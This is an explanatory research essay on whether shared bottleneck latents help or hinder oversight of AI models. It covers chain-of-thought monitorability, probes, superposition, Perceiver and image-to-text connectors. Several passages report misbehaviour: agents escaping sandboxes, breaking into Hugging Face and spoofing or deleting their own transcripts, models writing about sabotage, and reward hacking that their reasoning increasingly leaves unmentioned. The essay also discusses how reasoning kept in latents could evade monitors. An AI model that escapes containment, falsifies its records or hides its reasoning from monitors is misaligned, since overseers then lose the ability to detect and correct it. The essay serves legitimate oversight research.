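# Shared bottleneck latents and the oversight of AI models

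## Background: what can be read in a model, and by whom

A latent is a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) that a model computes and that a person cannot read as they would text or an image. A shared bottleneck latent is one of a small set of latents through which a neural network passes its information on the way from input to output. Many kinds of system use them, including image models that condense a picture into a few hundred vectors and language models that run the same layers many times over one internal state. Engineers usually build them in to save computing power or get better answers, but this choice also changes what people can read to learn what a model is doing.

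That matters more now that models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running code, browsing the web and calling other software. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). They tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

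### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens in the 2017 English-German translation model). It replaces each token with a vector (512 numbers long in the standard 2017 model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A hidden state is the vector at one position in the text after one of the layers. "Activations" is the general term for the numbers a model computes along the way.

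Within a layer, information moves between positions by attention. The layer multiplies each vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a query scores 2 against one key and 0 against another, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the result is a blend of the two values in that proportion.

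In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same set of vectors, while in cross-attention the queries come from one set and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used cross-attention to connect the half of their model that generated the translation to the half that processed the source sentence. Cross-attention returns exactly one vector per query, regardless of the size of the other set, so sixty-four queries over a million vectors produce sixty-four vectors. Many of the designs in the following sections rely on this property.

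A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, and in an ordinary language model it yields one token. The output layer converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

### Why long reasoning passes through the written text

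Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before they answer or act. Developers adopted it because it makes models better at hard problems. It is useful for oversight because of how information moves through the model. During a forward pass, information moves up from layer to layer and, through attention, across from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. For the bottom layers to use an intermediate result computed in the top layer, the model must write a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass.

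A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of consecutive computation before it has to write a token, so a calculation that needs 600 consecutive layers must pass through the text at least nine times. Opaque serial depth makes this precise by measuring the longest stretch of computation between readable points. Each pass through the text also carries little information. A token chosen from 37,000 carries about 15 bits, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192.

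*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, bases a case for safety on the claim that current models have an "externalized reasoning property": on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. The architecture guarantees only that the working memory passes through tokens. People can understand those tokens because models are trained on human text, and the paper grants that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

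Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the necessity of writing out reasoning from the propensity to do so. A model that cannot complete a sabotage without long planning must put some of the planning in the text. On an easier task it may still write "Let's sabotage", as models in several experiments did, but it doesn't have to. A monitor can use such statements when they appear, but a clean transcript is not strong evidence of good behaviour, since the model may have done the relevant reasoning in its activations. The necessity argument also depends on whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues leave open.

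Measurements support the practical claim. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) ran 13 evaluations across 24 environments and compared monitors that saw different parts of a model's record. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer chains were easier to monitor. One exception was Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about flattering the user is visible, where monitorability was very low. When the researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, the reasoning the models wrote before replying helped the monitor more than the replies did.

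In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak described all this as luck. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where people could judge them only by their behaviour. The 2025 paper warns that the luck may not last. Researchers were already building models that do multi-step computation in latents, and the paper says such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". It suggests that a developer with such an architecture should consider whether to go ahead with it, and should explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. By September 2026, the worry was about a specific model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) relayed a press report that the model uses a technique that leaves less of its reasoning visible.

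Monitoring can fail even when a model reasons in text rather than in latents. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three failures: the chain of thought omits the information a monitor needs, it contains the information in a form nobody can follow, or it is clear but the monitor still judges wrongly. Illegible text already occurs. In *人类，越来越难理解AI*, the technology writer Techno 之王 (2026) reports findings by Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, on the reasoning of frontier models. Words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became far more frequent as training went on, and Schoen estimates that they kept something close to their English meaning about a third of the time. Better monitors might learn to cope with illegible text, but they cannot read information that never reached the text, which is the loss to expect when reasoning moves into latents.

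### Who can read what

An overseer may have access to a model's outputs and actions, its chain of thought, or its activations. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) adds the messages agents send one another, which a monitor can read like any other output if they are in words.

Users see a model's outputs and actions. Whether they also see its chain of thought depends on the product, and many developers withhold the full text. In 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with three outside models that give access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because embarrassment or legal risk might then push developers to train the reasoning to look safe, and it would stop being informative.

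Outside auditors get only the access that the developer agrees to give them. Schoen could read the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's models because Apollo works closely with the company, which Techno 之王 describes as rare access. The investigation of a July 2026 incident showed the limits of outside access. Agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had escaped their sandboxes and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that METR's 91-page report never uses the word "activation". They also could not question the main model involved. The agents had looked into ways to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts", and METR found successful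 small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Outside access may become more regular. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer, and reports that Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

The developer can read everything, including activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of internal monitoring that start with classifiers on activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and eventually people. However, a developer may not use this access. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Henry, its current chain-of-thought monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it was not running at the time.

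Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone who downloads one can read every number in it. That is why so much of the research on latents uses them. When a closed model moves from written to latent reasoning, users and auditors lose the ability to read reasoning that the developer may still be able to recover.

### Tools for reading vectors

Access to activations is of little use without a way to interpret them. A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property. To detect deception, for example, they collect hidden states from honest and deceptive transcripts, label them, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is near 1 when the state *h* comes from a deceptive transcript and near 0 otherwise, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information that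 distinguishes the two kinds of transcript, but the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about deception. If all the deceptive transcripts were about money, the probe may only detect talk of money.

The **logit lens** feeds a hidden state from the middle of the model directly to the output layer, with no extra training. This gives a list of the tokens that the state most resembles. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and "Paris" tops the list halfway through the model, the answer has probably formed by that point. But the output layer is trained to work with final hidden states. A middle layer may hold a plan or a running total in some other form, so the list can be gibberish even when the state contains a lot of information.

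**Causal intervention** tests whether a model uses the information a researcher believes a state holds. Suppose the task is (3 + 4) × 2 and one hidden state seems to hold the sum, 7. The researcher runs the model on (3 + 6) × 2, copies the corresponding state into the original run, and checks the answer. A change from 14 to 18 is good evidence that the state holds the sum and that later steps depend on it. If the answer stays at 14, either the reading was wrong or the model also gets the sum from somewhere else. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar test for written reasoning, which is to alter a chain of thought and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the text may not reflect the reasoning that produced the answer.

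Researchers often score probes and monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks a deceptive transcript above an honest one 90% of the time, while random guessing gives 0.5. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for each bad transcript it catches.

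### Understanding a model and catching it

Interpretability is the attempt to understand which internal parts of a model produce an output, and by what steps. Monitorability is narrower and more practical. OpenAI's researchers define it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating, and note that it depends on the monitor as well as the agent.

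A model can become easier to monitor without becoming easier to understand, and vice versa. A probe that reliably flags deception makes a model easier to monitor but may not reveal how the deception works, and the same is true of a chain of thought that contains "Let's hack". An image model might keep a separate vector for each object in a scene, which would let researchers follow how it counts the objects but wouldn't help an overseer tell whether a larger system is hiding something. OpenAI treats interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning as complements, each with its own blind spots. Whether a particular bottleneck makes the computation easier to follow is therefore a separate question from whether it makes misbehaviour easier to catch.

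When a model passes its information through a small shared set of latents, do people gain a convenient place to read and correct the model, or do they lose the written reasoning they had relied on? How much does the answer depend on who can access those latents and how good the tools for reading them are?

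## What a bottleneck is, and two arguments about oversight

Whether a small set of latents helps an overseer depends first on whether information can bypass it. Information can bypass some of the many narrow parts of a network that engineers call bottlenecks.

We can draw a model's computation as a graph in which each node is a number or vector that the model computes, and an arrow from node *a* to node *b* means that the model uses *a* to compute *b*. If A is a group of early nodes and C is a group of later ones, a bottleneck between them is a set of nodes B such that every path along the arrows from A to C passes through at least one node in B. Deleting B would therefore prevent A from affecting C.

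Suppose a network takes four inputs, computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₃ + x₄, and outputs y = z₁z₂. Every path from the inputs to the output passes through z₁ or z₂, so these two latents form a bottleneck. If z₁ is 5 and z₂ is 2, the output is 10, whatever the inputs were. Now suppose we add a skip connection from x₁ straight to the output, so that y = z₁z₂ + x₁. With the same two latents, the output is 11 if x₁ is 1 and 14 if x₁ is 4. The latents are no longer a bottleneck, because the new path avoids them both. The set {z₁, z₂, x₁} is still a bottleneck, but an overseer who watches only the latents will miss the direct effect of x₁ on the output.

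Transformers use skip connections. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so information can bypass the layer. The result of a single layer is therefore not a bottleneck. All the hidden states between two layers do form a bottleneck, but each token has its own hidden state, so for a long text this bottleneck consists of many thousands of vectors.

Written tokens are a bottleneck for only some paths through a model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the chain of thought a bottleneck "for serial computation". Anything that goes from the top layers back to the bottom layers must pass through a token. But when the model writes its answer, it can also attend directly to the prompt, so the chain of thought is not a bottleneck between the question and the answer. The model can therefore reach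 its answer by a route other than the reasoning it wrote.

### What can get through

A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a bottleneck can pass on. Let X be the input, Z the contents of the bottleneck, and Y anything the model computes from Z alone. Then

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, nothing downstream can hold more about the input than the bottleneck passed on. If Z records only whether a number is odd or even, no amount of later processing will recover the number. The words "from Z alone" are essential, and a skip connection makes them false.

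The same limit applies to an overseer's tools, so a probe or a translation that works only from Z cannot reveal more about the input than Z holds. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, and a reader may learn far less. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If someone multiplies a model's word vectors by a random invertible matrix, and multiplies the weights that receive them by the inverse, the model behaves exactly as before and the vectors hold just as much information, but every coordinate now means something different. Someone who had learned what the old coordinates meant would have to start again.

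### Capacity, frequency and meaning

Three properties of a bottleneck can vary independently: how much it can carry at each crossing, how often the model crosses it, and whether a person can understand its contents. Discussions of oversight often treat them as one.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits. A latent of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. The table applies these figures to four cases.

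| What crosses | Most it can carry | When it crosses | Can people read it by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A written token | 17 bits | Once per token | Usually |
| A symbol from a private code of 100,000 symbols | 17 bits | Once per symbol | No |
| A latent that the model feeds back to itself | 65,536 bits | Once per reasoning step | No |
| 64 latents that summarise an image | About 4.2 million bits | Once per image | No |

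These are maximums, and real use is far lower. After "the United States of", the token "America" adds almost no information. *Reflections on Neuralese* discusses an experiment in which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, fed its final vector back as its next input in place of a token. That vector has hundreds of times the capacity of a token, but the model's reasoning only shrank to between a third and a tenth of its former length. Capacity also depends on the precision of the numbers in a vector, not just how many there are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as *m* log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits for *m* numbers between −R and R, when differences smaller than δ are lost. For numbers between −1 and 1 with a resolution of 0.01, that is under 8 bits per number.

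A low-capacity channel can still carry a lot of information if it is used often. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens can carry up to 166,000 bits, more than twice what one 4,096-number latent holds. But each token carries at most about 17 bits, and an overseer can read each one as the model writes it.

Whether people can read a node depends mostly on training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, and checking whether training rewarded the node mainly for imitating human writing or looking good to people. A private code of 100,000 symbols fails both tests, even though it is exactly as narrow as English text.

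### Why a narrower bottleneck can be harder to read

Fewer numbers may be easier to read, depending on how training fits the network to a narrow space. The network can keep fewer features, where a feature is a property of the input such as "is in French", or it can keep many and let them overlap.

Elhage and colleagues worked out when each happens. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then rebuild the list:

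$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had five features of differing importance but only two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The network that dropped three features is easy to read because each dimension holds one feature, while in the pentagon each dimension mixes several.

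With three equally important, equally rare features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The reading for feature 1 is the dot product of *h* with w₁. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, then *h* equals w₂ and the reading is −0.5 instead of 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the reading is 0.5 instead of 1. ReLU corrects the first error by turning −0.5 into 0, but it leaves the second unchanged. If all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero and *h* is the same as if none were active. Shi and colleagues point out that no reader can tell these two states apart, so if the features were three warning signs, an overseer who saw only *h* could miss all three.

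Directions overlap more as the space narrows. If *d* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, and *d* is larger than *m*, their squared overlaps add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For the triangle this minimum is 1.5, which is exactly the sum of its six squared overlaps of 0.25 (each pair counts twice). For 10,000 features, the minimum is 10,000 when they share 5,000 dimensions and 90,000 when they share 1,000. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that, in a replication of the 2022 experiment, widening the bottleneck from 5 dimensions to 20 cut the average overlap roughly fivefold.

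How much a reader recovers also depends on the kind of reader. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single number, *h* = f₁ − f₂. If each is active 1% of the time, a reader that uses ReLU accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear reader, which can only multiply and add, accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. So a low score from a linear reader is poor evidence that a feature is absent.

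*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that large language models, not just toy models, operate in strong superposition. In the paper's own toy models, strong superposition gave lower error, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. If that holds for large models, developers have little reason to train superposition away. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) corrects the 2022 picture of overlap as noise by showing that overlap can help when features tend to occur together. For example, the stored value for "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The error of −0.5 applies to unrelated features.

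The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a much longer list. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that such a network cannot in general maximize compactness, accuracy and interpretability at once. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on those tests may therefore be weak evidence of what the model itself computes.

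### The argument that bottlenecks help

The argument that bottlenecks help oversight has four premises: the information that matters to a model's behaviour passes through a few places, people can read those places, the readings reflect what drives the behaviour, and training does not undo any of this. If all four held, an overseer could watch 64 vectors instead of millions and miss nothing important.

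The easiest premise to check is that everything passes through a few places, since anyone with the full design can trace the paths. But seeing what crosses a bottleneck does not by itself show what the model does with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a node is a snapshot of part of the computation and leaves out the algorithm. In the example with four inputs, a reader who sees that z₁ is 5 and z₂ is 2 cannot tell which inputs produced them, or that the next step is to multiply. Similarly, the model could combine several harmless-looking facts into a plan only after they cross a bottleneck.

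Superposition is the main reason to doubt that people can read those places, but some experiments suggest that they can. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the latents of models with up to 8 billion parameters encode meaningful steps of reasoning. The researchers also improved the models' reasoning by shifting the latents along directions their probes had found, which is better evidence than a probe score.

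But an accurate reading can still miss what drives the model's behavior. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, a causal intervention supports one higher up, and an explanation that correctly predicts cases it was not built to fit is at the top. Results at the lower levels can mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns that earlier researchers took as signs of latent reasoning also appear in comparable models without recurrence, and even in untrained ones. The latents' influence on the answer often came from a few directions, so a person could describe most of such a vector correctly and still miss the part that affected the answer.

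The premise about training depends on what developers reward. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which analyses a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. The analysis covers reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the training signal did not use the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. These figures are for written text, but a developer who trained a model against a probe on its latents would run the same kind of risk, since the model could learn to keep the information where the probe does not detect it.

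Training can also make a model easier to oversee. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes rewarding a model for chains of thought that have high mutual information with its own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. A bottleneck that is readable today could therefore become less readable, but it will not necessarily do so.

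### The argument that bottlenecks harm

The opposing case also has four premises: hard tasks need long serial computation, ordinary models must write some of that computation out as text, recurrence in latents removes that need, and no other way of reading a model is as good as reading its text.

Complexity theory gives some support to the claim about hard tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about planning in settings where each choice affects what happens next. Under widely believed conjectures, computations with few consecutive steps cannot solve all such problems, even if they do a lot in parallel. But the result is about problems in general, and a particular harmful act may be easy. Inserting a one-line flaw into a program, for example, may take very little planning. Korbak and colleagues think that sabotage and escape probably do require planning, but they expect exceptions,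 especially as people routinely trust AI systems with higher-stakes tasks.

Ordinary models are getting better at reasoning without writing, so they have to write less down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a chain of thought to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Lower perplexity is one of the main goals of training larger models, so a developer who never uses recurrence will still lose some of the protection that written reasoning gives. A partial remedy is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that such a model can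 be easier to monitor than a larger one of equal ability.

Recurrence could make the loss much faster. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns of this for models with opaque recurrence and for agents that send one another latents. The main objection is that a model may not use its capacity for latent reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two leading latent-reasoning models and found that on logic problems they could almost always reach the same answers without latent reasoning. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer would probably pay for recurrence in a large commercial model only if it was useful.

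The claim that no other reading is as good as text is the one most likely to change as tools improve. *Reflections on Neuralese* explains why translating latents is hard. No one has a collection of latents paired with correct English translations, so researchers have trained translators on indirect tasks, such as guessing the context that produced a vector. Such a translator could return "Please write me secure code" both for a model that intends to write it and for one that intends to deceive the user. By contrast, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that where latents were necessary, researchers could decode the expected reasoning from them in up to 65–93% of the cases that the model got right. That rate is high, but the researchers had two advantages that an overseer looking for deception lacks. They knew what reasoning to look for, and the models had no reason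 to hide it.

### How both arguments can be right

The argument that a bottleneck helps oversight compares it with a larger mass of unreadable activations, while the argument that it harms oversight compares it with written reasoning. The effect on oversight therefore depends on what would carry the information without the bottleneck.

The case against bottlenecks barely applies to a model that condenses an image into a latent array of 64 vectors before passing it to a language model. Without the array, the language model would receive thousands of image vectors, which aren't in words either, so no written reasoning is lost. The case for bottlenecks fits this design well because researchers have fewer vectors to search, although each may hold more features in superposition.

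A language model that used to write 2,000 words of reasoning might instead pass a continuous thought, a latent in place of a token, from each step to the next. Even if the latents are few, easy to locate and impossible for information to bypass, they are less useful to an overseer than the text was, unless someone can translate them reliably. Similarly, an AI agent's memory becomes harder to oversee if a file of latents replaces notes in English, but may not if the file replaces a larger store of raw activations.

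Both arguments can hold for the same recurrent model. A researcher who wants to understand it may find it helpful that its state passes through one small set of latents instead of being spread over every layer and position. But a company that chose it over a model that writes out its reasoning would give up a record that its monitors can read without special tools.

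## Latent arrays and the connectors between images and text

When a model condenses an image into a few vectors, an overseer loses no written reasoning, but whether the overseer gains anything depends on what information the vectors keep and whether anyone can interpret it. Perceiver, a network from DeepMind, is a useful first example because several later designs use its central mechanism.

### Perceiver, step by step

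Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, wanted one architecture that could take images, sound or 3D points without a redesign for each. The obstacle was the cost of attention. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, and full self-attention compares every pixel with every other, which takes about 2.5 billion scores per layer. Perceiver compares the pixels with 512 latents instead, which takes 50,176 × 512, or about 25.7 million. It works as follows:

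1. Each pixel enters as a vector of 261 numbers: three colour values and a 258-number code for its position. Attention ignores order, so without the code the network could not tell where a pixel was.
2. The 512 latents, of 1,024 numbers each, start at values that the network learned in training. These are the same for every image.
3. The latents query the pixels by cross-attention, and the network adds what each latent receives to what it already held.
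4. The latents exchange information through six layers of self-attention. Each layer needs only 512², or 262,144, scores.
5. The network repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has read the image eight times. From the second read on, the queries depend on the image, so what one read finds can direct the next.
6. The network averages the 512 latents into one vector of 1,024 numbers and computes a score for each of 1,000 classes from it.

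Perceiver computes about 218 million attention scores, counting one set per layer, while 48 layers of full self-attention over the pixels would need about 121 billion. It correctly classified 78.0% of test images on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, two well-known networks designed for images, scored 77.6% and 77.9%.

The number of times the network reads the image matters for oversight. If it reads the image once, every path from the pixels to the answer passes through the latents as they stand after that read. If it reads eight times, latents saved after the first read lack whatever the later reads added, and only the array after the eighth read is a bottleneck for the whole image. A version with a single read scored 76.7%, so a developer who wanted one place to inspect would have lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

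Perceiver's 512 latents hold 524,288 numbers, while the image's 50,176 pixels hold only 150,528 colour values. At 16 bits per latent number and 8 bits per colour value, the latent array could hold about seven times as many bits as the image. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't force Perceiver to discard anything at this point. An overseer has far fewer latents to search than pixels, but each latent can hold far more information than a pixel.

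The network compresses information most when it averages the latents. If one latent has +3 in some coordinate and another has −3, the two cancel, and the classifier cannot use either value. An overseer who wants to know what the answer could have depended on would do better to look at the 1,024 averaged numbers than at the array.

A latent array can also keep details that are irrelevant to the task. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, trained small networks to answer questions about coloured letters on a grid, such as whether a red "a" is present. The training grids had at most five distracting letters, and the test grids had up to 40. A Perceiver-like network with 256 latents and a transformer with cross-attention between question and grid performed best. The researchers then checked whether similar grids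 also produced similar activations near the output. The correspondence was closest in the same two networks, which suggests that they kept a lot of information about the whole grid. But the grid had only 100 cells, fewer than the number of latents, so the experiment doesn't show what a narrow array would keep.

### Routes around the latents

Perceiver's single average is enough to predict a label but not an output with many parts. *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) replaced the average with output queries, one for each element of the output. Each query reads the latents by cross-attention. For example, to estimate how a pixel moves between two video frames, the model uses a query that contains the pixel's position and gets back a direction and a distance.

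Each output depends on the latents and on its own query, so the latents alone are a bottleneck only if the queries carry nothing from the input. Whether they do varies by task, but the queries in the following three tasks carry none. For filling in missing text, the query is a learned code for the position. For classification, it is a fixed learned vector. For reconstructing video and sound, it consists of codes for position and type of data.

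In two tasks, the queries contain features from the input. For motion between video frames, the query includes image features at the point in question, and for the strategy game StarCraft II, it consists of a unit's features. The bottleneck is then the latents and the queries together. Only local information bypasses the latents, since each query carries features from its own point and anything about the rest of the scene must still come through the latents. Attention modules normally also add the query to their output, which would let the image features bypass the latents directly. Jaegle and colleagues sometimes left this step out of the decoder because adding the query made learning harder. Even then, the features in the query affect which latents it draws on.

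Perceiver IO also tested narrow arrays, which hold fewer values than the input. The researchers passed 16 frames of video, the soundtrack and a label for the action through one array and trained the network to rebuild all three. The clip has about 2.4 million colour values. The largest array, with 784 latents, held about a sixth as many values, and the smallest, with 196, about a twenty-fourth. Between the largest array and the smallest, video quality fell only from 24.4 to 23.2 decibels (a measure of closeness to the original), but sound quality fell from 27.0 to 14.2. The network with 784 latents named the right action for 10.2% of clips. When the researchers gave the label more weight in training, they could raise this to 45%, but the video got worse. The size of a narrow array therefore limits how much information it can keep, and the training objective strongly affects which information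 it keeps.

Text generation needs a further change, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues, 2022) gives each of the most recent inputs its own latent, which can draw only on that input and earlier ones. Each latent therefore has a known function, to predict what follows its position.

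Hawthorne and colleagues tested the design on sequences of 131,072 tokens whose first half was random bytes and whose second half mirrored the first. A model with 1,024 latents reproduced the second half of 12 new sequences without an error. Each latent only had to fetch the next byte, and the full input stayed available for later predictions, so the result doesn't mean that 1,024 latents stored 65,535 random bytes. An overseer can learn from a saved copy of such latents what the model was using at that moment, but not what it could still look up.

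### What attention maps show

Cross-attention gives every latent a score for every pixel, and researchers can draw each latent's scores as a map. Jaegle and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a dog. In the first read, the dog was clearly visible in several of the maps. In later reads, the maps showed fine plaid patterns. The plaid probably comes from the position codes, which are sines and cosines of the coordinates, since it disappeared when the network learned its own codes.

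The maps don't establish that the early latents encode the dog. They show the scores before softmax, because the weights after softmax were too sparse to interpret. If one pixel has a scaled score of 8 and another a score of 2, the weaker pixel looks a quarter as bright on the map but gets only about one four-hundredth of the stronger pixel's weight.

Even a map of the final weights would show only where information came from. A latent receives value vectors that the network computes from the pixels, and the map would look the same whether these vectors preserved brightness and dropped colour or did the reverse. Six layers of self-attention follow each read, so information may then move from one latent to another.

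Perceiver IO's language model has the same problem. Some of its attention maps picked out capital letters and punctuation, and Jaegle and colleagues suggest that these help the model because they mark where words begin and end. This explanation is plausible, but it would take a probe to show that the latents hold word boundaries, and a causal intervention to show that the model uses them.

### Connecting images to a language model

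A language model can process any vector of the right width, so developers can give it images by adding a connector, a small network that converts the output of an image encoder into such vectors. The connector in *Flamingo* (2022) is a resampler that, following Perceiver, uses a fixed set of learned queries to read any number of features from an image or video. It always returns 64 vectors, which selected layers of the language model use through added cross-attention blocks. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the hidden states of the text supply the queries in these blocks. BLIP-2 (2023) has a similar module, the Q-Former, with 32 learned queries.

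In Flamingo, the image can influence the text only through those 64 vectors, but the text doesn't pass through them, so they are a bottleneck only for vision. The resampler also doesn't receive the user's question as input, so it cannot keep a small visual detail just because the question is about it.

Many models have no latent array. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied three open-weight models whose connectors compress by different amounts.

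| Model | Connector | Vectors in and out | Numbers in and out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | Converts each vector separately | 576 → 576 | 589,824 → 2,359,296 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merges four neighbouring vectors into one | 576 → 144 | 737,280 → 516,096 |
| Idefics2 | Perceiver resampler | 576 → 64 | 663,552 → 262,144 |

LLaVA passes on one vector per image patch, so it has no small set of latents to monitor. Qwen2.5-VL compresses the patches moderately, and each of its vectors still corresponds to a known part of the image. In Idefics2, any of the 64 vectors can draw on any part of the image, so a person who decodes "knife" from one of them doesn't know where the knife is.

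These models date from 2023 to 2025. According to *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), newer models still convert image features into vectors for a language model, but often with more elaborate connectors and image preprocessing. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish this part of the design, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models have a bottleneck between image and text.

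### What connectors lose

Li and colleagues measured information loss in two ways. In one, they found each image's nearest neighbours among thousands of other images, before and after the connector, and counted how many stayed the same. About half did for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did for Qwen2.5-VL.

This shows that connectors rearrange the vectors, but not that they lose information. A connector that stretches some directions and shrinks others will change which images are neighbours, even if the change is exactly reversible. In Qwen2.5-VL the rearrangement seems to have been useful. Its top-five score on a test of finding photographs of the same bird species rose from 11.7% before the connector to 26.4% after it. The score fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

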